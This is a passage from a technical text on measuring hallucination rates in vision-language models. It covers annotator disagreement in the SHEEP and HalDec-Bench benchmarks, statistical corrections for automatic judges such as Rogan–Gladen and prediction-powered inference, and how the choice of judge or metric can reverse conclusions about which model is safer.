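Adding annotators helps correct careless mistakes, because independent slips rarely coincide, but it doesn't settle disagreements such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. If 60 percent of people would say it does, a majority vote gives "yes" 65 percent of the time with three annotators and 98 percent of the time with 101. The larger panel makes the label look almost certain, although 40 percent of people would still reject it.

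A more precise definition helps with the teddy bear, but it can replace one kind of dispute with another. Tyukavina and colleagues discuss maps that define forest as land with more than 70 percent tree cover. This rule settles whether open woodland counts as forest, but interpreters then struggle with pixels whose tree cover is close to 70 percent.

### How often SHEEP's annotators agreed

The SHEEP dataset gives an idea of how common disagreement is. Three annotators marked the hallucinated passages in each response, and Mickus and colleagues measured their agreement in three ways.

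Presence agreement measures whether annotators agree on whether a response contains any hallucination. Its coefficient is free-marginal and here equals 1 minus twice the share of annotator pairs who disagree, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from coin tossing. Type agreement measures whether annotators chose the same kind of error, such as an invention or a wrong count, for the first passage they marked. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, on the responses in which all the annotators marked something. Span agreement is the number of characters that both annotators marked, divided by the number that at least one marked.

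When three annotators split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree. The share of responses with a split is therefore 1.5 times the share of disagreeing pairs:

| Selection | Presence agreement | Pairs that disagree | Responses with a split | Type agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random** | 0.41 | 29.5% | 44% | 0.43 |
| **Preselected** | 0.46 | 27% | 41% | 0.50 |
| **Human-written** | 0.57 | 21.5% | 32% | 0.63 |

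Because of these splits, the hallucination rate depends heavily on how many annotators must mark a hallucination before a response counts. At least one annotator marked a hallucination in 65 percent of the random test responses. If 44 percent of those responses are splits, as in the random set as a whole, all three annotators marked one in only about 21 percent.

Annotators agreed even less on which words were wrong. For the preselected responses, span agreement averaged 0.42, or 0.31 if the annotators also had to choose the same type. One French response describes a black sheep grazing. All three annotators marked inventions in it, so they agreed on presence and type. The guidelines asked them to mark the minimum that would need changing, but one marked 90 of the 168 characters, another 111 and the third all of them. Their overlap averages 0.59, and the hallucinated share of the response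 is 54, 66 or 100 percent, depending on the annotator.

Agreement was highest on the human-written responses, probably because each writer inserted one kind of mistake and had to make sure that an annotator could find it from the image alone. Model responses aren't written under this rule, and their errors can be vague or spread over several sentences. A difference in annotator skill is an unlikely explanation, since the same group worked on all three sets.

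Mickus and colleagues count the higher agreement on human-written examples as an advantage, and it is one for testing hallucination detectors, because such tests need answers that people are sure of. But benchmark builders should not report agreement measured on clear, curated examples as the agreement for ordinary model output. In SHEEP, annotators split on 32 percent of the human-written responses and 44 percent of the random ones.

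Average agreement over a whole dataset can also hide large differences between languages and models. For the model-generated responses, presence agreement ranged from 0.32 in French to 0.50 in Chinese, and from 0.30 for Qwen3-VL to 0.50 for Gemma 3. Each language had only 11 or 12 annotators, so a few unusually strict or lenient people could account for part of the gap between languages.

### Several rates from the same labels

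Suppose that three annotators check 1,000 answers from a model. All three flag 40 answers as hallucinated, exactly two flag another 60, exactly one flags another 110, and nobody flags the remaining 790. The hallucination rate depends on the rule for combining the labels:

| Rule | Calculation | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| **All three must flag the answer** | 40 ÷ 1,000 | 4.0% |
| **Leave out every disputed answer** | 40 ÷ 830 | 4.8% |
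| **Majority vote** | 100 ÷ 1,000 | 10.0% |
| **Average share of flags (soft labels)** | 350 ÷ 3,000 | 11.7% |
| **One flag is enough** | 210 ÷ 1,000 | 21.0% |

The margin of error from sampling is only about 1.9 points for the majority rate, so the rule for resolving disagreements matters far more than the number of answers. A reader would not learn this from the usual agreement figure, because presence agreement here is 0.77 by SHEEP's formula, much higher than in any of SHEEP's three sets.

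The choice of rule can also decide which of two models looks better. Suppose all three annotators flag 60 of a second model's answers, exactly two flag another 30, and only one flags another 40. The second model's hallucination rate is higher than the first's if all three must agree (6 against 4 percent), slightly lower by majority vote (9 against 10 percent), and much lower if one flag is enough (13 against 21 percent).

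The pattern of flags helps explain why annotators disagree. If their only errors were missed hallucinations, made independently and at the same rate, the 40 answers with three flags and 60 with two would mean that each annotator misses a third of hallucinations. About 30 answers would then have a single flag, but 110 do. The other 80 must come from false alarms, from hallucinations that are unusually hard to see, or from answers that people can reasonably judge either way. A majority vote would count all 110 as free of hallucinations, whatever the reason for the flag.

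Excluding disputed answers is worse for estimating a rate because it removes the difficult cases. It lowers the rate to 4.8 percent, although 210 answers had at least one flag. Excluding them is easier to defend for testing a detector on clear cases, as long as the builder publishes the number excluded for each model.

Soft labels preserve disagreement by recording the fraction of annotators who flagged an answer. If one of three annotators flags it, the label is 0.33. SHEEP's files give such values for each passage of text. Scoring against these labels can reward a detector for giving intermediate probabilities where annotators disagree. But a soft label gives a careless flag the same weight as a considered one, and three annotators provide only a very rough estimate of the fraction of a hundred people who would flag the answer.

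Seeking consensus corrects careless mistakes. Suppose the annotators discuss the 170 disputed answers and find that 70 were slips, 45 of which were missed hallucinations and 25 false alarms. The other 100 remain open because the image is unclear or the definition allows both labels. The rate is then at least 8.5 percent (40 + 45 answers) and at most 18.5 percent. This range is narrower than the original 4 to 21 percent, and the remaining uncertainty reflects real doubt. Pressing the annotators to agree on the last 100 would produce a single figure, but it might reflect only the most confident annotator's judgment.

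Accepting several labels works well for the teddy bear, or for a vehicle that one person calls a van and another calls a truck. A caption with either word would count as correct. Accepting several answers works less well for yes/no probes, because if both "yes" and "no" are acceptable, we can't use the question to distinguish a good model from a bad one.

### The "unknown" label in HalDec-Bench

Annotators can report some of this doubt themselves if the form lets them. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to label each sentence of a caption as correct, incorrect or unknown. "Unknown" covers objects too small to recognise and claims about things a photograph can't show, such as a smell or the wind. The benchmark, which tests hallucination detectors, has about 104,000 sentences labelled correct or incorrect and excludes the unknown ones from scoring.

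Saito and colleagues gave more weight to the votes of annotators who had done well in a pilot. They themselves reviewed any sentence that one of these trusted annotators, or any two annotators, called incorrect, and they decided the remaining ambiguous cases. In a final check of 539 sentences, they found 97 percent of the labels correct. A 3 percent error matters little for the captioning model ShareGPT, which hallucinates in 26.6 percent of its sentences, but it could matter a great deal for GPT-5, whose rate is 6.5 percent.

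The "unknown" label keeps annotators from having to guess, but excluding the sentences given that label affects the hallucination rate. Suppose that 5 percent of GPT-5's sentences had been labeled unknown. Its rate over all sentences would then be between 6.2 percent, if none of the unknown sentences were hallucinations, and 11.2 percent, if all of them were. A model that often describes things an image can't show, such as a breeze or the smell of coffee, could have many unknown sentences, none of which would count against it.

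Under SHEEP's guidelines, annotators should mark factual statements that the image cannot verify, such as "This is a beach in Thailand" under a picture of an ordinary tropical beach, but not "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. An unverifiable claim is therefore a hallucination in SHEEP but may not be counted in HalDec-Bench. Two teams could each follow their own guidelines correctly and still publish different rates for the same captions.

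Saito and colleagues acknowledge that people have different standards for what counts as a hallucination. They focus on whole sentences partly because they expect marking the exact words to be more subjective. The low span agreement in SHEEP is consistent with that expectation.

### How map validators handle doubtful places

Tyukavina and colleagues cite remote-sensing work by Powell in which expert interpreters disagreed on about 30 percent of cases. In a study by Pengra, interpreters agreed 88 percent of the time overall, but 94 percent on water and only 46 percent on disturbed land. Interpreters generally agreed less on rare classes than on common ones, so an overall figure can be least informative about the class that matters most.

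Stehman and Foody ask validators to report the share of ambiguous places and recommend keeping them in the analysis. Tyukavina and colleagues also oppose dropping places where interpreters were unsure. Maps are probably less accurate there, so dropping those places would make a map look better than it is. Instead, interpreters can rate their confidence in each label, and the validator can calculate accuracy separately for confident and doubtful labels. A hallucination benchmark could do this by asking annotators one extra question about each answer.

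Interpreters can also give a place a primary and a secondary label. The validator then calculates accuracy twice, once counting only matches with the primary label and once accepting either. The 2025 guidelines warn validators not to use secondary labels just to reduce the number of disagreements with the map. They should use them to show how uncertain the reference is.

Gopal and Woodcock developed a more detailed version in 1994. For each place, an interpreter rates every possible label from 1 ("absolutely wrong") to 5 ("absolutely right"), with 3 meaning reasonable or acceptable. Under the MAX rule, the map is correct only if its label has the highest rating. Under the RIGHT rule, any label rated 3 or higher is correct. Suppose an annotator rates "no" as 4 and "yes" as 3 for the question about a bear in a picture of a teddy bear. A model that answers yes has hallucinated under MAX but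 not under RIGHT. The difference between the two hallucination rates is the share of answers that count as hallucinations only on a strict reading of the question.

Differences between interpreters also make estimates less certain than the usual margin of error suggests. Tyukavina and colleagues describe three ways to include these differences in the standard error. Several interpreters can each label the whole sample, or they can all label just a random part of it. The third method, which Xing and Stehman proposed in 2024, takes the least labeling because each interpreter labels a different part, with no overlap.

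The last method works because the variation among the parts' results reflects both random sampling and differences in how interpreters label. Suppose five annotators each label a random fifth of 1,000 answers and find hallucination rates of 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 percent. The overall rate is 10 percent, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.9 points. But the five rates have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and dividing that by √5 gives a standard error of 2.0 points. With only five annotators, the multiplier for a 95 percent interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the margin of error is 5.6 points, about three times the usual 1.9. This wider margin still does not account for mistakes that all the annotators share.

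### When more than one rating is reasonable

Disagreement among human annotators also makes it harder to check an automatic judge, a model that replaces them. The usual check compares the judge with one "gold" label per item, often a majority vote. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examine what happens when some items have more than one reasonable rating. They call such rating tasks indeterminate.

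Guerdan and colleagues trace differences between ratings to differences of interpretation, error and forced choice, where a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable still has to pick one. They propose asking for a response set instead, in which raters select every option they consider reasonable.

Forced choices alone are not enough to work out the response sets. If 60 percent of raters answer yes and 40 percent answer no, each rater may accept only the answer they gave, or all of them may accept both and 60 percent happened to pick yes. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without rater error, the response sets can be recovered only if the options cover every case, for example by including "maybe" for people who accept both. In their simulations, one rating per item with complete options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without them. Adding the missing option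 to a hallucination benchmark may therefore help as much as adding two annotators per item.

In a case study, Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial models to judge online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The usual method selects the judge that most often matches the majority label. They compared that judge with the one that most often agreed with the human raters on whether to allow or suppress a comment, counting a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label.

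The dataset contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume what share of people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they set this share at 30 percent, the usual method selected Claude Sonnet 3.5, which made the same decision as the raters for 55 percent of comments, compared with 84 percent for Mistral Small. The selected model's agreement rate was about a third lower, consistent with the paper's headline figure of 34 percent.

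The result depends heavily on that assumption. When the share was 20 percent or less, the usual method picked the best judge. One of the alternatives, which compares response sets by their squared error, did much worse when the share was zero. It picked Mistral Small, which in that case matched only 6 percent of the decisions. The case study shows that forced choices can lead to the selection of a bad judge, but not how often they do. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the later conference version, reports an improvement of up to 31 percent and, according to daily.dev, covers nine commercial models and eleven rating tasks.

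Annotators probably disagree more about toxicity than about whether a photograph shows a dog, so the effect on object hallucinations may be smaller. It could be larger for open descriptions, which include guesses about moods, jobs and relationships.

### Is there one true label?

Map validators usually assume that there is one right answer. Stehman and Foody explain that the standard theory treats the label of each sampled place as a fixed fact, and needs an additional model to allow for inconsistent interpreters. There are good reasons to make the same assumption about invented objects. A photograph shows a real scene, and someone who was there could usually say whether it contained a dog. If benchmark builders accepted every disagreement as a difference of opinion, a model could invent any object that is hard to rule out without being penalised, and careless annotators would have no reason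 to look again. A blind user who asks whether there is a step ahead also needs a single answer.

By contrast, Mickus and colleagues write that what counts as a hallucination is often subjective. Under their guidelines, if a model writes "The man is a teacher", annotators should mark "teacher" as a hallucination unless the image makes this very clear, for instance because he is standing in front of a classroom of students. Even if he is a teacher, the statement is a hallucination if the image does not support it. Annotators who label this example differently are therefore disagreeing about how much evidence is enough.

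It is therefore much more reasonable to assume one true label for statements that the image contradicts than for statements it fails to support. A benchmark builder can ask annotators to label the two kinds separately. For contradictions, it makes sense to work towards a single answer through consensus and better images. For unsupported statements, the builder has to choose a standard of evidence, and a hospital may want a stricter one than a photo-sharing app. Publishing each annotator's labels, as Mickus and colleagues do for SHEEP's training data, lets readers recalculate the hallucination rate with a stricter or more lenient rule.

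## Can an automatic judge replace human labels?

Three annotators read every response in SHEEP. That takes too long for a benchmark with tens of thousands of answers, or for a company that wants a new hallucination rate every week. Many teams therefore use an automatic judge, which flags answers that seem to contain a hallucination. Judges make mistakes, so a rate based only on their flags can be several times the true rate. A few hundred human labels are enough to correct this bias. The number of human labels the judge saves depends on how accurate it is and how common hallucinations are.

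### Why the raw count is biased

A judge's sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean answers that it leaves alone. The flags come from both groups:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose that 82 of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination and that the judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. The judge flags 74 of the 82 and 46 of the 918 clean answers, so the flagged rate is 12 percent, while the true rate is 8.2 percent.

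The bias can go either way, because false alarms raise the flagged rate and missed hallucinations lower it. With this judge, the two cancel out only when a third of all answers are hallucinated. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones. That judge overstates a model's accuracy if the true accuracy is below 75 percent and understates it if the true accuracy is higher. Good models rarely hallucinate, so a judge will usually overstate their hallucination rates.

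### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen faced the same problem in 1978 with screening tests for disease. Their solution was to turn the equation around:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the judge in the example, this gives (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.85, or 8.2 percent.

In practice, the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a collection of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. This adds uncertainty, which Lee and colleagues include in the standard error:

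standard error = √(F × (1 − F) ÷ n + T² × Se × (1 − Se) ÷ h + (1 − T)² × Sp × (1 − Sp) ÷ c) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Here F is the flagged rate among n judged answers, T the corrected rate, Se the sensitivity, Sp the specificity, and h and c the numbers of hallucinated and clean answers in the calibration set. When hallucinations are uncommon, most of the uncertainty comes from the last term, the judge's false alarms. An approximate rule from Lee and colleagues would assign about 420 of 500 calibration labels to clean answers. A tester can only approximate this split, because nobody knows which answers are clean before they are labelled.

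The correction becomes unreliable when hallucinations are rarer than the judge's false alarms. If the true rate is 1 percent, the judge in the example flags about 5.9 percent of answers, with 0.9 points from real hallucinations and 5 points from false alarms. With 200 clean answers in the calibration set, the estimated false alarm rate has a standard error of 1.5 points, which is larger than the true hallucination rate. About three times in ten, the estimated false alarm rate would exceed the flagged rate, and the formula would give a negative hallucination rate. Software usually reports such results as zero, which a reader could mistake for evidence that the model doesn't hallucinate.

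Lee and colleagues also calculated when the corrected estimate is more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. Even with unlimited judged answers, a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity helps only if the true rate is between 17 and 83 percent. At 95 percent for both, the range is 6 to 94 percent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another text benchmark, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

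### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. People label a random subset of the answers, and the tester subtracts the judge's average error on that subset from its flagged rate on the rest:

estimate = flagged rate on the large set − (flagged rate − human rate) on the subset

Suppose the judge flags 12 percent of 10,000 answers. In a random subset of 500 further answers, it flags 60 and people find hallucinations in 41. The judge's rate on the subset is 3.8 percentage points too high, and subtracting this from 12 percent gives an estimate of 8.2 percent. The correction works whatever causes the judge's errors, as long as the subset is random. Errors in the human labels carry over into the estimate, so the team also has to decide beforehand how to treat answers on which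 annotators disagree.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge:

estimate = human rate on the subset + λ × (flagged rate on the large set − flagged rate on the subset)

Setting λ (lambda) to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge out. The tester chooses the λ that minimises the variance, which is about 0.58 in the example. A poor judge gets a λ close to 0, so it does little harm to the estimate.

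*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance possible with these data. The paper also compares the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and only 10 percent of the votes (41 to 49) used for calibration. The 90 percent intervals for one model's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

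An interval 96 points wide covers almost the whole range of possible win rates, from 0 to 100 percent. PPI++ had only modest success in this test. An ordinary 90 percent interval from 41 human votes alone is at most about 26 points wide, so these judges saved no human work. They agreed with people only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

A better judge saves more human labels, but the savings shrink when hallucinations are rare. With the judge in the worked example and 10,000 judged answers, PPI++ makes 500 human labels as informative as about 985 if the true hallucination rate is 8.2 percent, but only about 570 if it is 1 percent.

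*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make better use of small calibration sets. The method estimates the hallucination rate and the judge's error rates together, while limiting the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. This adds some bias but reduces variance. The average squared error was up to about 9 percent lower than with other methods that treat all answers alike. When the method also sorted answers by the judge's confidence, the error was up to about 30 percent lower than with the strongest alternative. These gains are useful but would not make up for a poor judge.

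### When the population changes

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction despite its higher variance, because it can remain valid when the calibration set comes from a different population. The correction assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations. PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same, but that error changes with the hallucination rate even when sensitivity and specificity do not.

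Suppose developers improve the model until only 2 percent of its answers are hallucinated. The same judge now flags 6.7 percent. If the tester reuses the old calibration set, the methods give very different results:

| Method | Margin of error at 8.2%, with 500 human labels | Estimate with old labels when the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| **Human labels alone** | ±2.4 points | 8.2% |
| **Rogan–Gladen** | ±2.4 points | 2.0% |
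| **PPI** | ±2.1 points | 2.9% |
| **PPI++** | ±1.7 points | 5.2% |

PPI++ has the smallest margin of error but, of the three methods that use the judge, the largest bias after the change, because it relies more on the old human labels, which describe the old model. Chen and colleagues assume that the calibration set is a random sample of the population under study, and leave changes in the population to future work. They recommend PPI++ and Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen, but for different situations. PPI++ is the better choice for testers who can label a fresh random sample for each measurement, and Rogan–Gladen for those who have to reuse old labels.

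But the Rogan–Gladen estimator loses its advantage if the judge's error rates change. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen if the judge reacts to the length or style of an answer. A new model that writes longer descriptions gives the judge more statements to misread in each answer, so the judge's specificity could fall. The tester can't detect that drop without new human labels.

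### Counting pixels and estimating area

Map makers have the same problem when they estimate how much forest a region contains. The obvious method is to count the pixels labeled as forest and multiply by the area of a pixel. This has the same bias as counting a judge's flags. Czaplewski (1992), in *Misclassification bias in areal estimates*, warned that if a map mislabels even a small percentage of a common class as a rare one, it can severely overestimate the area of the rare class.

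Remote-sensing researchers compared two corrections more than thirty years ago. The "classical" correction uses the rates at which the map gives each label to places of each true class, and it extends the Rogan–Gladen correction to many classes. The "inverse" correction uses the share of each true class among places with a given map label. For the judge in the example, people would find a hallucination in about 61.8 percent of the flagged answers and 0.94 percent of the others. The judge flags 12 percent of answers, so the inverse estimate of the hallucination rate is 0.12 × 61.8 + 0.88 × 0.94, or 8.2 percent.

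Czaplewski and Catts (1992), in *Calibration of Remotely Sensed Proportion or Area Estimates for Misclassification Error*, tested the classical and inverse methods on a simulated landscape based on aerial photographs and 282 field plots in North Carolina. The inverse method was better on every criterion. With only four classes and 50 to 100 reference plots, 25 to 40 percent of the classical estimates were unusable, for example because they gave a class a negative area, while almost none of the inverse estimates were unusable. For two of the eight sets of classes, the classical method needed 2,000 plots to match the precision of the inverse method with 200 to 400. Czaplewski and Catts recommended 500 to 1,000 plots.

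Their plots were a simple random sample of the region, the same condition that favours PPI++ over Rogan–Gladen. The results agree because, for yes/no labels, the efficient estimator that Chen and colleagues derive amounts to the inverse correction, and PPI++ with the best λ matches it in large samples. Hallucination researchers have in effect repeated map makers' earlier comparison.

The inverse correction is the same weighted estimate that gave 2.8 percent for the deforested area in the earlier example, which map makers call an error-adjusted area. If a tester uses the judge's flags as strata, and people label 200 flagged and 300 unflagged answers instead of 500 random ones, the margin of error falls from 1.7 to about 1.3 points. The 1.3 figure is approximate because the 300 unflagged answers would contain only about three hallucinations.

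### Youden's J and shared calibration

The denominator in the Rogan–Gladen formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's J, the rescaled balanced accuracy mentioned earlier. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags hallucinated and clean answers at the same rate. When the true rate rises by 1 point, the flagged rate rises by J points, or 0.85 points for the judge in the example. The correction divides by J to undo this, which also magnifies any error in the numerator. At a J of 0.2, an error of 1 point becomes 5 points.

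A team comparing several models may want to calibrate the judge once and use the result for all of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong. The study compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam for which the correct answers are known. Two judges decided whether each answer was right. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen according to one of them, Mistral Large, with 95 percent intervals:

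| Method | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| **True difference** | +4.8 points | +0.3 points |
| **Raw judge score** | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| **Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration** | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| **Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration** | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| **PPI++, separate calibration** | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

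Gemma was better than Qwen at biology, but the estimate with shared calibration put it 33 points behind, and its interval excluded the true difference by a wide margin. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's biology answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

The raw difference already had the wrong sign, and shared calibration could not have fixed it. If the formula uses the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, the specificity term cancels when one corrected rate is subtracted from the other, leaving the raw difference divided by J. As long as J is positive, shared calibration can only magnify that difference, not change its sign. The corrected difference of −33.0 is close to the raw difference of −12.7 divided by a J of 0.38.

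The same could happen with captions. Suppose model A hallucinates in 6 percent of its answers and model B in 4 percent. Because B's answers are longer, the judge wrongly flags 8 percent of its clean answers, compared with 3 percent of A's. If the judge's sensitivity is 90 percent for both models, it flags 8.2 percent of A's answers and 11.3 percent of B's. B then looks 3.1 points worse than A, although it hallucinates less, and correcting both rates with a shared J of 0.85 would increase the gap to 3.6 points.

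Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. In biology, this would have given a clear warning. In maths, the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared estimate was still wrong. A small difference in J is not enough, partly because a judge can be stricter with one model and still have the same J for both, since higher sensitivity can offset lower specificity.

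Separate calibration is safer but needs twice as many labels, and it did not fix the biology comparison. The Rogan–Gladen interval became too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the right sign but overstated Gemma's lead, and its interval narrowly excluded the true difference. In such cases, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a more favourable estimator.

### Three judges on RSHBench

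Judges can also differ greatly from one another. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RSHBench, a benchmark of 371 questions about satellite and aerial images. Models must explain their reasoning as well as answer. Three judges decide whether each response contains a hallucination, and the overall rate uses their majority vote. People also labeled 100 randomly chosen responses. GPT-5.2 agreed with these labels on 95 percent of the responses, Qwen3-max on 75 percent and Gemini-3-pro on 67 percent.

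Even with only 100 items, the gap in agreement between GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-pro is real, since their Wilson intervals are 89 to 98 percent and 57 to 75 percent. A correction needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which can't be worked out from agreement alone. But Liu and colleagues also report kappa and the Matthews correlation, and with all three scores we can work out the counts, though not which label is "hallucinated". J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is the same either way, at about 0.88 for GPT-5.2, 0.53 for Qwen3-max and 0.32 for Gemini-3-pro.

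The choice of judge changes both the ranking of the models and whether a method appears to reduce hallucinations. LLaVA-1.5-7B has the highest hallucination rate of the eight unmodified models when Gemini-3-pro is the judge (66.6 percent) and the lowest when GPT-5.2 is (48.5 percent). Liu and colleagues developed RADAR, a method that aims to reduce hallucinations by zooming in on the relevant part of the image. It lowered the rate of one model, GeoZero, by 11.9 points according to GPT-5.2 and 12.7 according to Qwen3-max, but Gemini-3-pro showed no comparable drop. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max match human labels more closely than Gemini-3-pro does, which supports the method.

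Liu and colleagues use the majority vote because it should be more stable than a single judge. This makes sense when the judges are about equally good, but if these three made independent errors, their majority would be right about 90 percent of the time, less often than GPT-5.2 alone. It would be better to use the human labels to choose the best judge and correct the hallucination rate it estimates. This would require enough labels to estimate the judge's errors separately for each model tested.

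### Is the rate below a limit?

A company may not need an exact hallucination rate, only good evidence that the rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) develops a test for this. The test starts by assuming that the true rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the judge's flags make that assumption implausible.

The test first converts the limit into a flagged rate. If the limit is 10 percent and the judge has 90 percent sensitivity and a 5 percent false alarm rate, the judge would flag 0.10 × 90 + 0.90 × 5, or 13.5 percent, of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. The test then sets the cut-off below this rate to allow for chance variation in both the judged answers and the calibration set. With 10,000 judged answers, the same 500 human labels as before, and a 5 percent risk of certifying a model at the limit, the cut-off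 is 11.7 percent.

The model in the example has a flagged rate of 12 percent, so it fails, although its estimated true rate is 8.2 percent. If the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cut-off would be 12.9 percent and the model would pass. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these rates the "Oracle Gap" and found it in all the practical methods they compared. Their own test was worse than PPI-based tests at recognising safe models, but they accept this because their test shows how the judge's error rates affect the decision, which helps a team choose a judge.

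When the limit is strict, using the judge can be worse than using the human labels alone. For a limit of 1 percent, a model passes only if the judge flags less than about 4.1 percent of its answers. A model that never hallucinates would fail, because the judge would wrongly flag about 5 percent of its answers. The 500 human labels alone would be enough to certify this model, because if people found no hallucinations in 500 random answers, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.6 percent on its hallucination rate.

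### When the judge changes between measurements

A dispute about European forests shows what can happen when the measuring instrument improves during a study. In 2020, Guido Ceccherini and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) reported in *Nature* that logging had risen abruptly after 2015. They estimated that harvested biomass had increased by 69 percent and harvested area by 49 percent, which is the version of the area figure that later critics discuss most. They suggested that growing demand for wood under EU policies was a likely cause. The EU was debating its new forest strategy at the time, and according to Bangor University's *Is forest harvesting increasing in Europe?*, the study set off a heated scientific and political argument.

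The study used Global Forest Change, a set of annual maps of forest loss made from Landsat satellite images. In *Concerns about reported harvests in European forests*, Palahí, Valbuena and colleagues (2021) argued that the jump came largely from changes in how the maps were made. Better images and more sensitive methods had improved the detection of forest loss since 2013, especially in 2015. The same maps showed similar jumps in parts of Asia and North America. In Sweden and Finland, where the study found the largest increases, thinning accounts for two thirds of the harvested area. Thinning removes only some of the trees, so it is easier to miss than clear-cutting.

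Palahí and colleagues also objected that the study counted pixels instead of estimating the area from a reference sample. The study had checked for places that the map wrongly showed as logged, but not for logging that the map had missed, which was essential because the number of missed places had changed. Forest loss that the older maps missed could also appear later, under the wrong year. Palahí and colleagues add that the study counted some storm and insect damage as logging, and that timber harvests rose by only about 6 percent. The harvest figure is not conclusive, because the amount of timber and the area logged can grow at different rates.

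A second critique, *Quantifying forest change in the European Union* (Wernick, Ciais and colleagues, 2021), objected that the study had inferred a long-term trend from a three-year spike. Ceccherini and colleagues answered both critiques in *Reply to Wernick, I. K. et al.; Palahí, M. et al*. After rechecking the maps for Sweden and Finland, they lowered the increase in harvested area there from 54 to 35 percent and attributed the difference entirely to a 2015 change in the mapping algorithm. They called the algorithm change undocumented, while Palahí and colleagues pointed out that the website offering the data warned against using it for trends. Both sides now accept that detection changed. This accounts for about a third of the reported increase in the two countries, and the remaining rise is still substantial.

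A better judge can create a false trend in the same way. Suppose the true hallucination rate stays at 8.2 percent, but a team switches from a judge with 70 percent sensitivity to one with 90 percent sensitivity and the same specificity. The flagged rate rises from 10.4 to 12 percent, so the model appears about a sixth worse. If the judge is a commercial model that its provider updates without notice, the team may not know that the judge has changed.

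The team can avoid this by saving all the answers it tests. When the judge changes, the team can run the new judge on the old answers, so that both periods are compared using the same judge. It can also run the new judge on answers that people have already labelled. Fiedler notes that this gives the judge's error rates without new human work. If the model has changed as well, people need to label a random sample of the new answers, including some that the judge did not flag.

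## When does the choice of metric reverse a safety conclusion?

Like a new judge, a new metric can make a model look worse although its answers have not changed, and it can do so even when every label is correct. The ranking of models on POPE changed when present objects became rare, and again when Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels. In this section the questions, answers and labels stay fixed and only the formula changes. This change alone can reverse three conclusions that people often draw from hallucination scores: that one model is safer than another, that a method for reducing hallucinations worked, and that a model is good enough to use.

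### Which of two models is safer?

Many models can decline to answer, and tests differ in how they count this. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 80 | 40 |
| **Wrong** | 12 | 15 |
| **Declined** | 8 | 45 |
| **Wrong, out of all questions** | 12% | 15% |
| **Wrong, out of questions attempted** | 13% | 27% |
| **Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly** | 60% | 25% |

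Model A looks safer on two of the rates and much less safe on the third. Someone planning to ask many questions needs the rate per question, and someone who has just received an answer needs the rate per attempt. The third rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't give the right one.

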